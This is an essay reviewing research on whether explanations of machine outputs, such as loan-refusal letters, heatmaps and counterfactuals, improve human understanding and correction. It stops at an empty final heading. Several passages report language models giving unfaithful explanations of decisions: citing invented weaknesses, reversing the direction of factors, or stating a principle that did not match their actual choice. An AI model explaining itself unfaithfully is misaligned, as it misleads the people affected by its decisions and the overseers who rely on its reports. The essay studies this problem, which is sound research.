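# Whether and how explanations of machine outputs improve human understanding and correction

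## What an explanation of a machine output is and what it is meant to achieve

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field that tries to make the outputs of computer systems understandable to the people who use them or are affected by them. In this field, an explanation is information given with a machine's output, such as a credit decision, a diagnosis or a page of text, to show why the machine produced it. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish local explanations, which account for a single output, from global ones, which describe the logic of the whole system. For example, a borrower who has been refused a loan usually wants a local explanation of that decision.

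Schwalbe and Finzel trace the idea of explaining machine outputs to 1958, when the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed programs that would reason in a formal language, so that people could follow the reasoning and adapt it. Expert systems grew out of that approach and lost favour in the 1990s. Neural networks have since become the more powerful method, but people don't write their rules. Training sets millions of numbers, and an engineer who reads them learns very little about why one borrower got a loan. There is now also a legal reason to explain outputs. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) points out that Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act covers decisions based on the output of a high-risk system, including credit scoring, and gives the person affected a right to a "clear and meaningful explanation" of the system's part in the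 decision.

What an explanation should achieve depends on who receives it. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists three aims for the person affected by a decision: to understand why it was made, to have grounds for contesting it, and to learn what to change to get a different result next time. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) adds other recipients. A loan officer wants to judge the loan itself better, a developer wants to find where the model errs, and an auditor wants to know whether the model's behaviour is lawful. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) treats "being an explanation" as an interaction, not a property of statements, because what counts as an explanation depends on what the person already knows and is trying to do.

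Despite these differences, there is a common picture of how explanation works. *Explainability as a Requirement for Hardware* (2023) summarises two versions of it. In both, explanatory information produces understanding, which then serves whatever goal the person has. Correction, in which a person catches and fixes a machine's mistake, is one such goal and probably among the most demanding.

### One refusal, explained four ways

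Suppose a bank scores its applicants with this formula and approves anyone who reaches 5 or more:

score = 2 × (income in tens of thousands) − 3 × (missed payments) + (years in present job)

An applicant with an income of 30,000, two missed payments and four years in the job scores 6 − 6 + 4 = 4, and the bank refuses the loan. Lundberg and Lee (2017) remark in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, which is true of this formula. The formula is a useful example because a reader can check every explanation of the refusal against it by eye, which nobody can do with a real credit model.

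A feature attribution scores how much each part of the input raised or lowered the output. The method needs a baseline to measure these changes from, such as the average applicant, who has an income of 40,000, one missed payment and three years in the job, and scores 8 − 3 + 3 = 8.

| Feature | This applicant | Average applicant | Weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (tens of thousands) | 3 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
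| Missed payments | 2 | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| Years in job | 4 | 3 | 1 | +1 |

Each attribution is the weight times the difference between the two applicants. Together they add up to −4, the full drop from the average score of 8 to 4. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, gives the same numbers for a formula of this type when the features are independent of one another. For more complicated models, it reveals the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected output, and averages these changes over every order in which the features could appear. The attributions still add up to the difference between the expected output and the actual one. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced an earlier method, LIME, which makes many altered copies of the case, collects the model's outputs on them, and fits a simple weighted sum that matches the model near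 the original case.

Even for a plain weighted sum, the attribution is not unique. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compares two definitions of the SHAP value. One gives the figures in the table, while the other accounts for correlations between features in the population. If low earners also tend to miss more payments, then learning that an applicant earns little lowers the expected score both because of the low income and because it suggests more missed payments. The second definition therefore shifts part of the attribution between the two features, although the bank's formula has not changed.

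A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter and colleagues proposed this form for automated decisions. In their example, a borrower who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 would have received it on £45,000. The applicant above would have been approved with one fewer missed payment, which gives a score of 7, or with 5,000 more income, which gives exactly 5. Wachter and colleagues think the ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible, but they also recommend offering several, because the person may be unable to make the smallest change. The applicant cannot undo a missed payment, for example, but might be able to earn more.

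Another counterfactual is that one more year in the same job would also bring the score to 5, enough to reach the threshold. The attribution listed years in the job as a point in the applicant's favour, at +1, because it compares the applicant with the average rather than with the threshold, and four years is better than average. Both explanations are correct, but an applicant who saw only the attribution could easily overlook that waiting a year would be enough.

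An example-based explanation shows similar past cases and how the machine classified them. The bank might show the applicant two earlier borrowers. One had the same income, the same two missed payments and three years in the job, and was refused with a score of 3. The other had an income of 40,000 but otherwise the same record as the applicant, and was approved with a score of 6. The reader has to work out what separates the two cases. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, sorts these kinds of explanation by the question a user would ask the system: attributions for "why?", counterfactuals for "how to?" (how to get the other result), and examples for "what else?".

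Finally, a language model can write the reason in prose: "We refused your application mainly because you missed two payments. Your income, which is below our average applicant's, also counted against you, but your four years in your present job counted in your favour." Van den Bulck and colleagues study systems in which one model makes the decision, SHAP computes the attributions, and a language model turns the largest ones into a letter. One letter, for a borrower in a German dataset from the 1970s, gave the main reason as a repayment period of 48 months, compared with an average of around 18 among approved applicants. It added that the borrower's credit history had helped.

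When a language model makes the decision itself and explains it, it has no separate attribution to copy from. Its explanation may be a short justification or a reasoning trace, which is the intermediate text the model writes before its final answer.

### Faithful, plausible, useful

Another letter might read, "We refused your application because the sum you asked for is high for your income." This explanation is false, because the formula has no term for the sum requested. Few applicants would find it odd, since lenders do weigh such things, but an applicant who halves the request and applies again will still score 4.

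*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects what drove the machine's output, from its plausibility, or how convincing it is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a reason, and assumes that the machine based its prediction on that reason.

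Usefulness is a separate quality, which Sun (2026) calls utility in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. An explanation is useful if it helps a person reach some goal, such as making a more accurate decision. Useful explanations are not always faithful, and faithful ones are not always useful. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that an explanation may closely reflect how a model works and still be too technical for anyone to act on. Conversely, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the machine is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would soon learn to trust answers with the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the machine reached its answer.

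Whether an explanation must be faithful depends on what someone does with it. The highlights in that thought experiment would help a user decide whether to accept an answer, but they would mislead an engineer who tried to repair the system by changing how it handles the highlighted words. Herrewijnen and colleagues' view that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation is therefore compatible with the thought experiment if it is limited to actions like the engineer's, which require a faithful explanation.

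Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic can always find an input on which the explanation does not match the model. They recommend asking how faithful a method is, and on which inputs.

Van den Bulck and colleagues gave five language models the three largest attributions behind unfavourable decisions in credit, employment and education, along with the direction of each (whether it counted for or against the person), and asked for a letter explaining the decision. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated the direction correctly for 98.6 per cent of the features, compared with 71 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 76 per cent for Ministral 14B, two small models. Most errors presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal. The small models did this with more than half of the helpful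 features, and the Claude model with 3 per cent. In a third of the student cases, all three attributions pointed towards passing, but two of the models still cited a weakness. Their letters told students with no failed classes that they had "faced challenges in the past".

These figures measure agreement with the attribution, which is only a summary of the model. By this measure, a letter that blamed the loan applicant's refusal on too little time in the job would count as false because the attribution for time in the job is +1, even though one more year would have secured the loan. Some of the errors may therefore be less wrong than the score indicates, although the invented weaknesses are harder to excuse.

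### From explanation to correction

Ribeiro and colleagues argue that people usually know something about the subject of a prediction, and can use that knowledge to accept or reject the prediction if they understand the reasoning behind it. This hope motivates much of the work on explanations. To cover correcting errors as well, the argument needs four premises.

1. The explanation reflects what drove the output.
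2. The person forms a right picture of the machine from it.
3. The person can compare that picture with what they know, and see the fault.
4. The correction means to the machine what it means to the person.

Each premise can fail while the other three hold. If each premise held in nine cases out of ten, independently of the rest, all four would hold in only about two cases out of three.

The false letter about the sum requested breaks the chain only at faithfulness. Suppose a clerk had in fact typed the sum wrongly. The applicant understands the letter, spots the error and has it corrected, and the system records the change. The score still stays at 4, because the letter gave a false reason for it. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) found a comparable letter in their own credit system. An applicant with an income of 92,000 had asked to borrow 92,000, and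 the system put the probability of default at 94 per cent, chiefly because of the size of the loan. The written explanation left out the loan size and instead cited the applicant's age, income and business plans, all of which had lowered the estimated risk. This was one case with a small language model of 2.7 billion parameters, so it gives no rate of failure, but the model reversed the direction of two of the main factors even though the prompt had stated it.

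Evidence is mixed on how well language models explain their own choices. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that the explanations of all 18 models tested helped other models predict what the explaining model would do in similar cases. But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car run into four men rather than steer it into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to steer the car into the men. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) used a more direct test. Small open models chose between candidate answers and stated what a rejected one lacked, and Rastogi then supplied the missing fact and asked again. In one group of three models, this changed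 the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but in another group there was no detectable difference. About 32 per cent of the specific complaints were about something that the candidate's profile did contain.

The second premise can fail even when the explanation is perfectly faithful. Suppose two missed payments lowered an applicant's score by six points, from 10 to 4. The explanation lists "missed payments: −3" because it compares the applicant with an average one, who has also missed a payment. The applicant may well conclude that the missed payments lowered the score by only three points, and that a clean record would have meant a 7. Researchers have used several methods to find out how a person has understood an explanation.

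Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of an explanation that helps people see a model's fault. A classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism reached 94 per cent accuracy on held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", which appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, nearly always ones about atheism. Readers can see that this is a fault because they already know that the word has no bearing on either subject. Chen and colleagues argue formally that such knowledge has to come from the reader. They show that, without some assumption about what people already know of the task, an explanation can improve a person's grasp of what the model will output but not of where the model is wrong. The loan officer also needs such knowledge. One who remembers that the bank itself lost one of the two payments will see that the refusal rests on an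 error, but a colleague who understands the formula equally well and lacks that memory will have nothing to object to.

Suppose the officer does remember. Schwalbe and Finzel define correctability as a person's ability to adapt a system in a targeted way, such as by relabelling its data or constraining how it learns. Here the officer only has to change the two to a one, which raises the score to 7 and gets the applicant the loan. This depends on the officer and the system counting the same events as missed payments. They may not if, for example, a payment arrived three days late. The officer could then enter a number that is right by one definition but wrong by the other, and the new score would be no better justified than the old one.

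## What counts as understanding a machine's decision

An explanation should give a person an accurate mental picture of the machine. Nobody can inspect that picture directly, so researchers infer it from what the person can do. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, goes further and defines understanding as an ability. On this account, people who understand something can draw correct conclusions about it, including what would happen if something were different. They can show this by controlling, predicting or explaining it, and the more situations they can handle, the better they understand it.

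At least four abilities matter for understanding a machine's decision: predicting the output, predicting how a change in the input would affect it, stating the rule, and spotting an error. A person who has one often has the others, but may not.

### Four people and one loan formula

Take again the bank's loan formula and the applicant with two missed payments, who scored 4 and fell one point short.

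Suppose a clerk has watched a few dozen loan decisions and noticed that people with two missed payments rarely get a loan. She correctly predicts that one such applicant will be refused, and she is right about most other applicants too. But when that applicant asks whether another 5,000 of income would help, she wrongly says no, because her rule leaves income out.

An older colleague gets both questions right. After twenty years he has a feel for how much income makes up for a missed payment, but he couldn't write down the formula. Ylikoski accepts this tacit understanding, though he thinks scientists need more because they have to state the principles they rely on. An auditor would presumably demand more too.

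A trainee knows the formula by heart but has forgotten that income is measured in tens of thousands. She thinks each extra thousand adds two points, so she tells the applicant that a raise of 1,000 will be enough, when it would bring the score to only 4.2.

None of these three would notice if the bank itself had lost a payment, but the cashier who took the payment would, even though she has never seen the formula. Asking what a person can do, and for which applicants, is therefore more useful than asking whether the person understands the decision.

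### Simulation as a measure

Prediction is the easiest of these abilities to score, and researchers usually test it in one of two ways. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the machine's output. In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input, the machine's output and an explanation, then predicts the output for a changed version of that input. In both cases, the score is the share of correct predictions.

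The score means little without a comparison. If a bank approves eight applicants in ten, anyone who always answers "approved" will be right 80 per cent of the time. An explanation's contribution is the difference in scores between people who saw it and people who didn't, on the same cases.

In forward simulation, the explanation can also give away the output. If a letter opens with "We refused your application", a person can predict the output perfectly without learning anything about the machine. Counterfactual simulation mostly avoids this problem, since the letter doesn't mention the result for the changed application. But if most of the changes are too small to alter the output, a person can usually be right by guessing "same as before".

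*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) counts people as understanding an algorithm if they can see which attributes cause its decision and can predict how changes would alter it. Its 199 online participants studied a graduate admissions algorithm that used a weighted sum of fifteen attributes to sort applicants into four grades, from strong reject to strong accept. A quiz tested their understanding with questions about unnamed attributes, alternative predictions and decisions.

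Each participant used one of four interfaces. Two were "white-box" and showed a bar chart of how the weighted attributes added up to the decision. The other two showed only the inputs and the decision. In each pair, one interface was interactive and let people change an applicant's attributes and see how the decision changed, while the other let them browse a fixed set of applicants.

The interactive interfaces raised both quiz scores and people's ratings of their own understanding, though they took more time. The bar chart raised quiz scores, but people did not feel that they understood the algorithm better. These results may not hold for other subjects. *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) reports that Bove and colleagues later tested interactive explanations for car insurance and found the opposite effect, which they thought might come from the change of subject.

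### What a quiz leaves out

A person can fully understand an explanation and still read more into it than it contains. Suppose the bank adds one point for each 5,000 of income and subtracts three for a missed payment. If it tells the applicant that 5,000 more income would have been enough, the applicant might wrongly conclude that income matters most to the bank. The explanation is correct, but it doesn't rank the factors.

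Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested for this directly. They showed 200 participants explanations of two simple models, a logistic regression and a decision tree. Each explanation described the model's structure, plotted its decision boundaries, gave a counterfactual, or listed how important each feature was. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it supported and one that went beyond it.

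People did best on the supported statements when they had the feature list or the picture of the boundaries, but they also over-read these two explanations most. A quiz that covers only what an explanation contains will therefore tend to favour the explanations that mislead people most about everything else. Those who over-read were more confident than those who saw that the information was missing. The errors came from the readers, because Xuan and colleagues used simple models whose explanations were faithful by construction.

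Interviews pick up other things a quiz misses. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, spoke with 30 people about an algorithm that Austria's employment agency had planned to use to sort job-seekers by their chances of finding work, but then shelved. Everyone received a flowchart and the same additional information, either as text, in conversation or interactively. They then worked through tasks, including explaining the algorithm in their own words, and discussed whether it was fair.

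To analyse the answers, Schmude and colleagues used six "facets" of understanding from education research: explaining, interpreting, applying, taking perspective, empathising and reflecting on oneself. They concluded that these cover both rational and emotional understanding. *Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) used the same facets but called the two kinds of understanding analytical and emotional. Its 43 participants took part in 8 focus groups and 12 single interviews. The people interviewed alone explored the explanations in more depth and did better on the tasks, while the groups were good at finding arguments for and against using the system.

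Whether empathy is part of understanding a machine is debatable. The Austrian algorithm took account of care duties only for women. Someone may understand what a low score would mean to a mother looking for work without being able to predict the score. On an abilities account, this is understanding of what the decision does to people. A person needs it to judge whether a system is fair, and an admissions quiz would not detect it. But the interviews can't show how much of this understanding came from the explanations, because all 30 people in the study received one.

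### The machine and the answer

An accountant who has seen the loan applicant's spending may know exactly why a loan would be a mistake, but that doesn't mean she understands the machine. Its formula doesn't include spending, and she couldn't predict what it would do with the next applicant.

Mathematics now offers an unusually clean example of this difference. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which its research system had found by running a non-public Anthropic model. The conjecture is about polynomials whose variables are all 0 or 1 and whose value stays between 0 and 1. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this one as an illustration:

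f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

The influence of a variable is the change in f when that variable flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₃ changes f by 0.1, which gives 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only in the half of cases where x₂ is 1, which gives 0.02. The conjecture was that some variable always has an influence above a minimum that depends on how much f varies and on the degree of the polynomial (the largest number of variables multiplied together), but not on the total number of variables.

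Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains why he and Andris Ambainis cared about the conjecture. If a quantum computer reads its input T times and answers yes or no, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can read the most influential variable, then the most influential one remaining, and so on until the polynomial hardly varies, when it can roughly estimate the quantum computer's answer. So on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer.

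A reader who has followed this argument understands why the conjecture matters, but not why it is true. The proof assistant Lean, in which a computer checks every step, accepted the proof. That settles that the conjecture is true, but doesn't explain why. Aaronson wrote that he had not yet understood the proof. He believed it because Lean had accepted it and because other experts had gone through it and understood it. Guy Blanc and three colleagues had already written an exposition for people who wanted to follow the proof.

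These steps don't always come so close together, and people can have a certified answer before anyone can explain it. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, another long-standing problem in theoretical computer science, along with a Lean certificate. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of the 372 results in that release had yet been understood by any human.

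Neither a certificate nor an exposition explains the system that found the proof. PSI reports that its system had a complete proof on the third day of its run and later improved the result twice. Aaronson does not know how much of this came from PSI's own software and how much from the model. An expert who has mastered the exposition could probably work out what happens to the theorem under a weaker assumption, but the exposition would not help them predict which open problem the system will solve next or where it will fail.

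Mathematicians can do without this second kind of understanding, because they can check a proof regardless of where it came from. A loan refusal comes with no such proof, so the loan officer has to judge it from what she knows about the applicant, the machine, or both.

### Feeling that one understands

Many studies measure perceived understanding by asking people how well they understand. Quizzes and prediction tasks measure demonstrated understanding instead. Rozenblit and Keil showed in 2002 that the two can differ widely. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes their procedure. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them and rated themselves again. After that they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read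 an expert's explanation, and gave another rating.

People's ratings of their own understanding fell sharply once they had tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was weaker for facts, film plots and procedures such as cooking pasta. According to Ylikoski, one of several causes Keil proposed is that people mistake information they can read off an object in front of them for knowledge in their heads. An explanation that stays on the screen while people rate their understanding could easily have the same effect.

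Part of the fall may come from general modesty rather than the discovery of a particular gap. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that trying to explain an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may also mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how its parts work. A counterfactual explanation invites this mistake because the applicant learns how to get a loan but very little about how the bank decides.

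Some evidence suggests that machine explanations produce an illusion of understanding. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, cite a study by Chromik and colleagues in which users overestimated their understanding after seeing explanations of single outputs, then lowered their ratings after taking a test. In the interviews for *Information That Matters*, 24 people received answers to their questions about an algorithm. They became more confident in their decisions about whether to adopt it, but had trouble judging how well they understood it.

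Shymanski and colleagues ran an experiment with placebic explanations, which look like explanations but add no information. They asked 189 people to choose the best age for imaginary Americans to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the best age. One group of 63 saw nothing more. Another also got a placebic explanation, for example that filing at 70 brings this person the most benefits in the long run. The last group got a real explanation, for example that this person will live long and should therefore file later to get larger monthly payments. All three groups then chose ages for ten new cases without help.

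| Group | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 2.87 |
| Placebic explanation | 3.05 |
| Real explanation | 2.52 |

People with real explanations did significantly better than those with placebic ones, but both groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent. The advantage of real explanations over no explanation was less certain, since it was significant for the bonus pay that participants earned for accuracy but not for the size of their errors.

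Satisfaction is not quite the same as perceived understanding, though. When Shymanski and colleagues asked people whether the agent's explanations had helped them understand, they could not show that the two groups differed or that they were equal. People who felt that the practice had prepared them well did tend to make smaller errors, with a correlation of −0.39, but liking the agent was unrelated to performance.

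The test also couldn't distinguish participants who had learned how the machine works from those who had learned how pensions work. The machine's ages were correct, so both groups would score equally well. Separating them would have required cases in which the machine was wrong.

Users' preferences can also mislead. *Better Together?* cites a study by Szymanski and colleagues in which lay users preferred visual explanations but performed better with text. The users had trouble reading the visuals correctly, and the researchers later developed a format that combined visuals and text.

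But perceived and demonstrated understanding can rise together. In *Is explanation the cure?*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Amsterdam, Wang (2026) tested explanations of recommender systems. Local explanations covered why the system recommended a particular film, global ones covered how it chooses in general, and joint ones combined the two. One joint explanation said that the system compared films with the viewer's profile and that this film was a 75 per cent fit. In the film experiment, joint explanations gave the highest perceived and demonstrated understanding. Eye-tracking showed that people looked at them for longer, and that those who looked longer understood more. In a second experiment, on news recommendations, joint explanations raised both kinds of understanding compared with no explanation.

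The joint explanations may have worked because they connected the rule to the case, leaving people less to work out for themselves. They may also have worked because they contained more information than either of the other explanations. Wang's results do not separate these two possibilities. People who knew little about AI generally gained little from the joint explanations.

### Prediction tasks, ratings and real decisions

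If understanding consists of several abilities, we may learn little about one from a test of another. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, using photographs of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate, and was wrong a quarter of the time. Its explanation was either four similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

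In one experiment, 183 people saw a plate of food, its true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. Buçinca and colleagues call this exercise, known as forward simulation, a proxy task because it stands in for the real one. In another experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 had the AI's recommendation with explanations, and the rest had either a recommendation without explanations or no AI.

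| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred by those predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by those making real decisions | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People caught more of the AI's errors when the explanation showed similar plates, but this could not be seen from the prediction scores. People making real decisions preferred the other explanation, with which they caught fewer errors. People doing the prediction task preferred the similar plates. A designer who had only the prediction task's preferences could not have known that they favored the more effective explanation, and would have wrongly expected users to prefer it too.

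Buçinca and colleagues think the cause is attention. People who must predict an AI's output from its explanation have to read it, but people making a decision can skip it and accept the recommendation. They suspect that this happened with the ingredient lists, which took more effort to check. In a follow-up, 11 people made the real decisions while thinking aloud, and 8 of them preferred the similar plates, as most people in the prediction task had. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay attention. The group was small and consisted mainly of graduate students, so this is only weak evidence for the idea.

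Buçinca and colleagues repeated the two main experiments with almost identical set-ups and got similar results. But the experiments covered only one topic and used a simulated AI. The tasks also differed in the information people had as well as in their goal, because only the people predicting the AI's output knew the true fat content. The results show that a prediction task can be a poor guide to what happens in real decisions, but not how often it will be.

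Prediction tasks still have several advantages. Buçinca and colleagues concede that realistic experiments take time and money and could slow the field down. For some people, prediction is the real task. An auditor who wants to know how a credit model treats part-time workers needs to predict its outputs, even if she never decides on a loan. Prediction tasks can also help show why an explanation failed. If loan officers keep accepting bad recommendations, a prediction task can show whether they misread the explanations or read them correctly and ignored them, two problems that need different fixes.

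Ratings have a narrower use, since they may indicate whether people will bother to read an explanation outside an experiment, when nobody is paying them to. Buçinca and colleagues would keep ratings for such purposes, alongside measures of how well people perform.

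## Whether explanations help people predict what a machine will do

If people see an explanation and still predict a machine's outputs badly, either the explanation is wrong about the machine or they misread the explanation. An experimenter can't tell which without knowing how the machine really decides, and that is rarely possible with a trained neural network. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by inventing a machine, so they knew how it decided.

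### Heatmaps that miss their target

The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, looked at jagged curves that a supposed AI sorted into Class A and Class B. Each curve was a random walk of 200 points with either a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B) added, 30 points long. Random walks already have peaks and valleys, so the added one was hard to pick out by eye. A heatmap drawn over the curve, in the style of a feature attribution, marked its position. The heatmap did not show whether it was a peak or a valley, so participants had to work out that part of the rule themselves. They predicted the AI's answer for 20 curves, with feedback after each, and then for 20 more without feedback. The heatmaps stayed on the screen throughout.

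Baer and colleagues gave one group heatmaps that marked exactly the right stretch. For the other three groups, they slid the highlight sideways until it overlapped the right stretch by 85, 70 or 55 per cent. At 70 per cent, the highlight missed about nine of the thirty relevant points and covered nine irrelevant ones instead.

| Overlap | People | Average accuracy | Named the right rule afterwards |
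|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would get 50 per cent right. People whose heatmaps had 70 or 55 per cent overlap did clearly worse than those with perfect heatmaps, so faithfulness matters. But going from 70 to 55 made almost no difference, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a drop of ten points or more, which would be two extra mistakes in 20. They interpret this as a threshold, and the individual scores fit that interpretation. Of the 51 people with perfect heatmaps, 23 got at least 80 per cent right, while nobody in the two lowest groups got more than 75. Worse heatmaps seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone a little worse.

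A steady decline that stops at the level of guessing would also produce roughly these four averages. Scores fell by similar amounts up to 70 per cent overlap, first by 6.6 points and then by 8.1. People were then only 4.4 points above guessing, so their scores could not fall much further.

The result for the step from 100 to 85 per cent is inconclusive. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Small errors in a heatmap may therefore do no harm, or they may lower scores by more than ten points, the limit Baer and colleagues had set for a negligible loss. Scores in both groups varied so much that about 50 people in each were too few to settle the question. The uncertainty matters because the researchers think differences of this size are plausible between real explanation methods.

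The heatmaps were faithful by construction, but only 14 of 51 people could say afterwards that local peaks and valleys decided the class. Others named the overall trend, the amount of variation or the position of the highlight. The failure therefore lay in how people interpreted the heatmaps.

Some participants also predicted well without correctly naming the rule. Of the 14 who named it, 12 predicted at least 80 per cent of the test curves correctly. But of the 23 who predicted that well, 9 named a wrong rule and 2 named none. Some of these 11 may have understood the rule tacitly, like the bank employee who has a feel for the loan formula but can't write it down. Others may have learned a trick for reading the heatmap without forming any idea of what the AI did, and the short typed answers aren't enough to tell the two groups apart.

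Participants' ratings of their own understanding were unreliable, so a user misled by a faulty explanation is unlikely to find out by asking themselves how well they understand. In the group with 70 per cent overlap, accuracy was close to guessing, yet 40 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59 per cent of those with perfect heatmaps. Ratings correlated consistently with accuracy only when the heatmaps were perfect, and even then the correlations were between 0.28 and 0.43.

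The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it cannot settle whether a bad heatmap is worse than none.

### Showing where, but not what

Earlier work on images found no clear link between faithfulness and prediction. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people to learn how real image classifiers behave, using one of six kinds of heatmap or none. People studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images without heatmaps. They did this three times, with new images each time.

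How much the heatmaps helped depended on the task. One classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. After the last round of training, people without heatmaps predicted its answers correctly 63 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for people who had trained with Grad-CAM, the best method. Another classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that laypeople can't tell apart by shape, and the best method raised people's accuracy from 79 to 86 per cent. In the last task, which used kit foxes and red foxes, the classifier often confused the two species, and none of the six methods helped.

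Colin and colleagues also tested how faithful each method was by deleting the pixels it ranked most important and measuring how far the classifier's score fell. The more faithful methods helped people no more than the less faithful ones and, if anything, slightly less.

Visual intuition may explain part of the conflict with Baer's result. Someone who sees a sloppy highlight fall half on snow and half on a dog, in image after image, can still guess that snow is the clue, because people recognise snow and know it is irrelevant to the breed. Nobody has such knowledge about a random curve. Baer and colleagues add that heatmap methods differ in appearance and complexity as well as in faithfulness, so comparing methods can't isolate the effect of any one of these. The deletion score is also weak because it depends on what replaces the deleted pixels and favours methods that use the same replacement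 internally. I conclude from the image study only that ranking heatmaps by this score is a bad way to choose one for people, not that faithfulness is unimportant to them.

Colin and colleagues give a different explanation for the fox result. A heatmap shows where the important pixels are, but not what about them matters. A highlight on a fox's ears doesn't show whether the classifier responds to their shape, width or colour, and the reader learns very little if the ears of both species look alike. To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that heatmaps helped less when the regions were more similar. They had only three tasks, so other differences between the tasks could also explain the pattern. But their explanation fits Baer's experiment, where people given a perfect heatmap still had to discover the peaks and valleys themselves.

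Explanations of models that classify text and tabular data can leave a similar gap. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) had 32 trained students predict the outputs of two models. One model rated film reviews as positive or negative, and the other estimated whether a person earned more than $50,000. The students made predictions before and after seeing one of five kinds of explanation. The model was wrong in half of the cases, so students could not do well just by giving the true answer.

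Only two of Hase and Bansal's twenty comparisons stood out. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 points, and explanations that showed a similar past case raised it by 9.5 points when students had to predict the effect of a changed input. Chance alone would produce about one result this strong in twenty comparisons. The margins of error were also wide, so the other methods may have had effects that the experiment was too small to detect.

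One explanation failed on a review that the model had rated positive, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events". A method called Anchor, which looks for words that are enough to produce the model's answer, picked out "bittersweet". Hase and Bansal then changed several words, including that one, and the rating turned negative. Anchor's rule covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it gave students no way to predict this. They needed to know which words the positive rating depended on, not just a word that was enough to produce it. Across all the methods, 7 of 13 predictions for this review were right.

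### Language models that explain themselves

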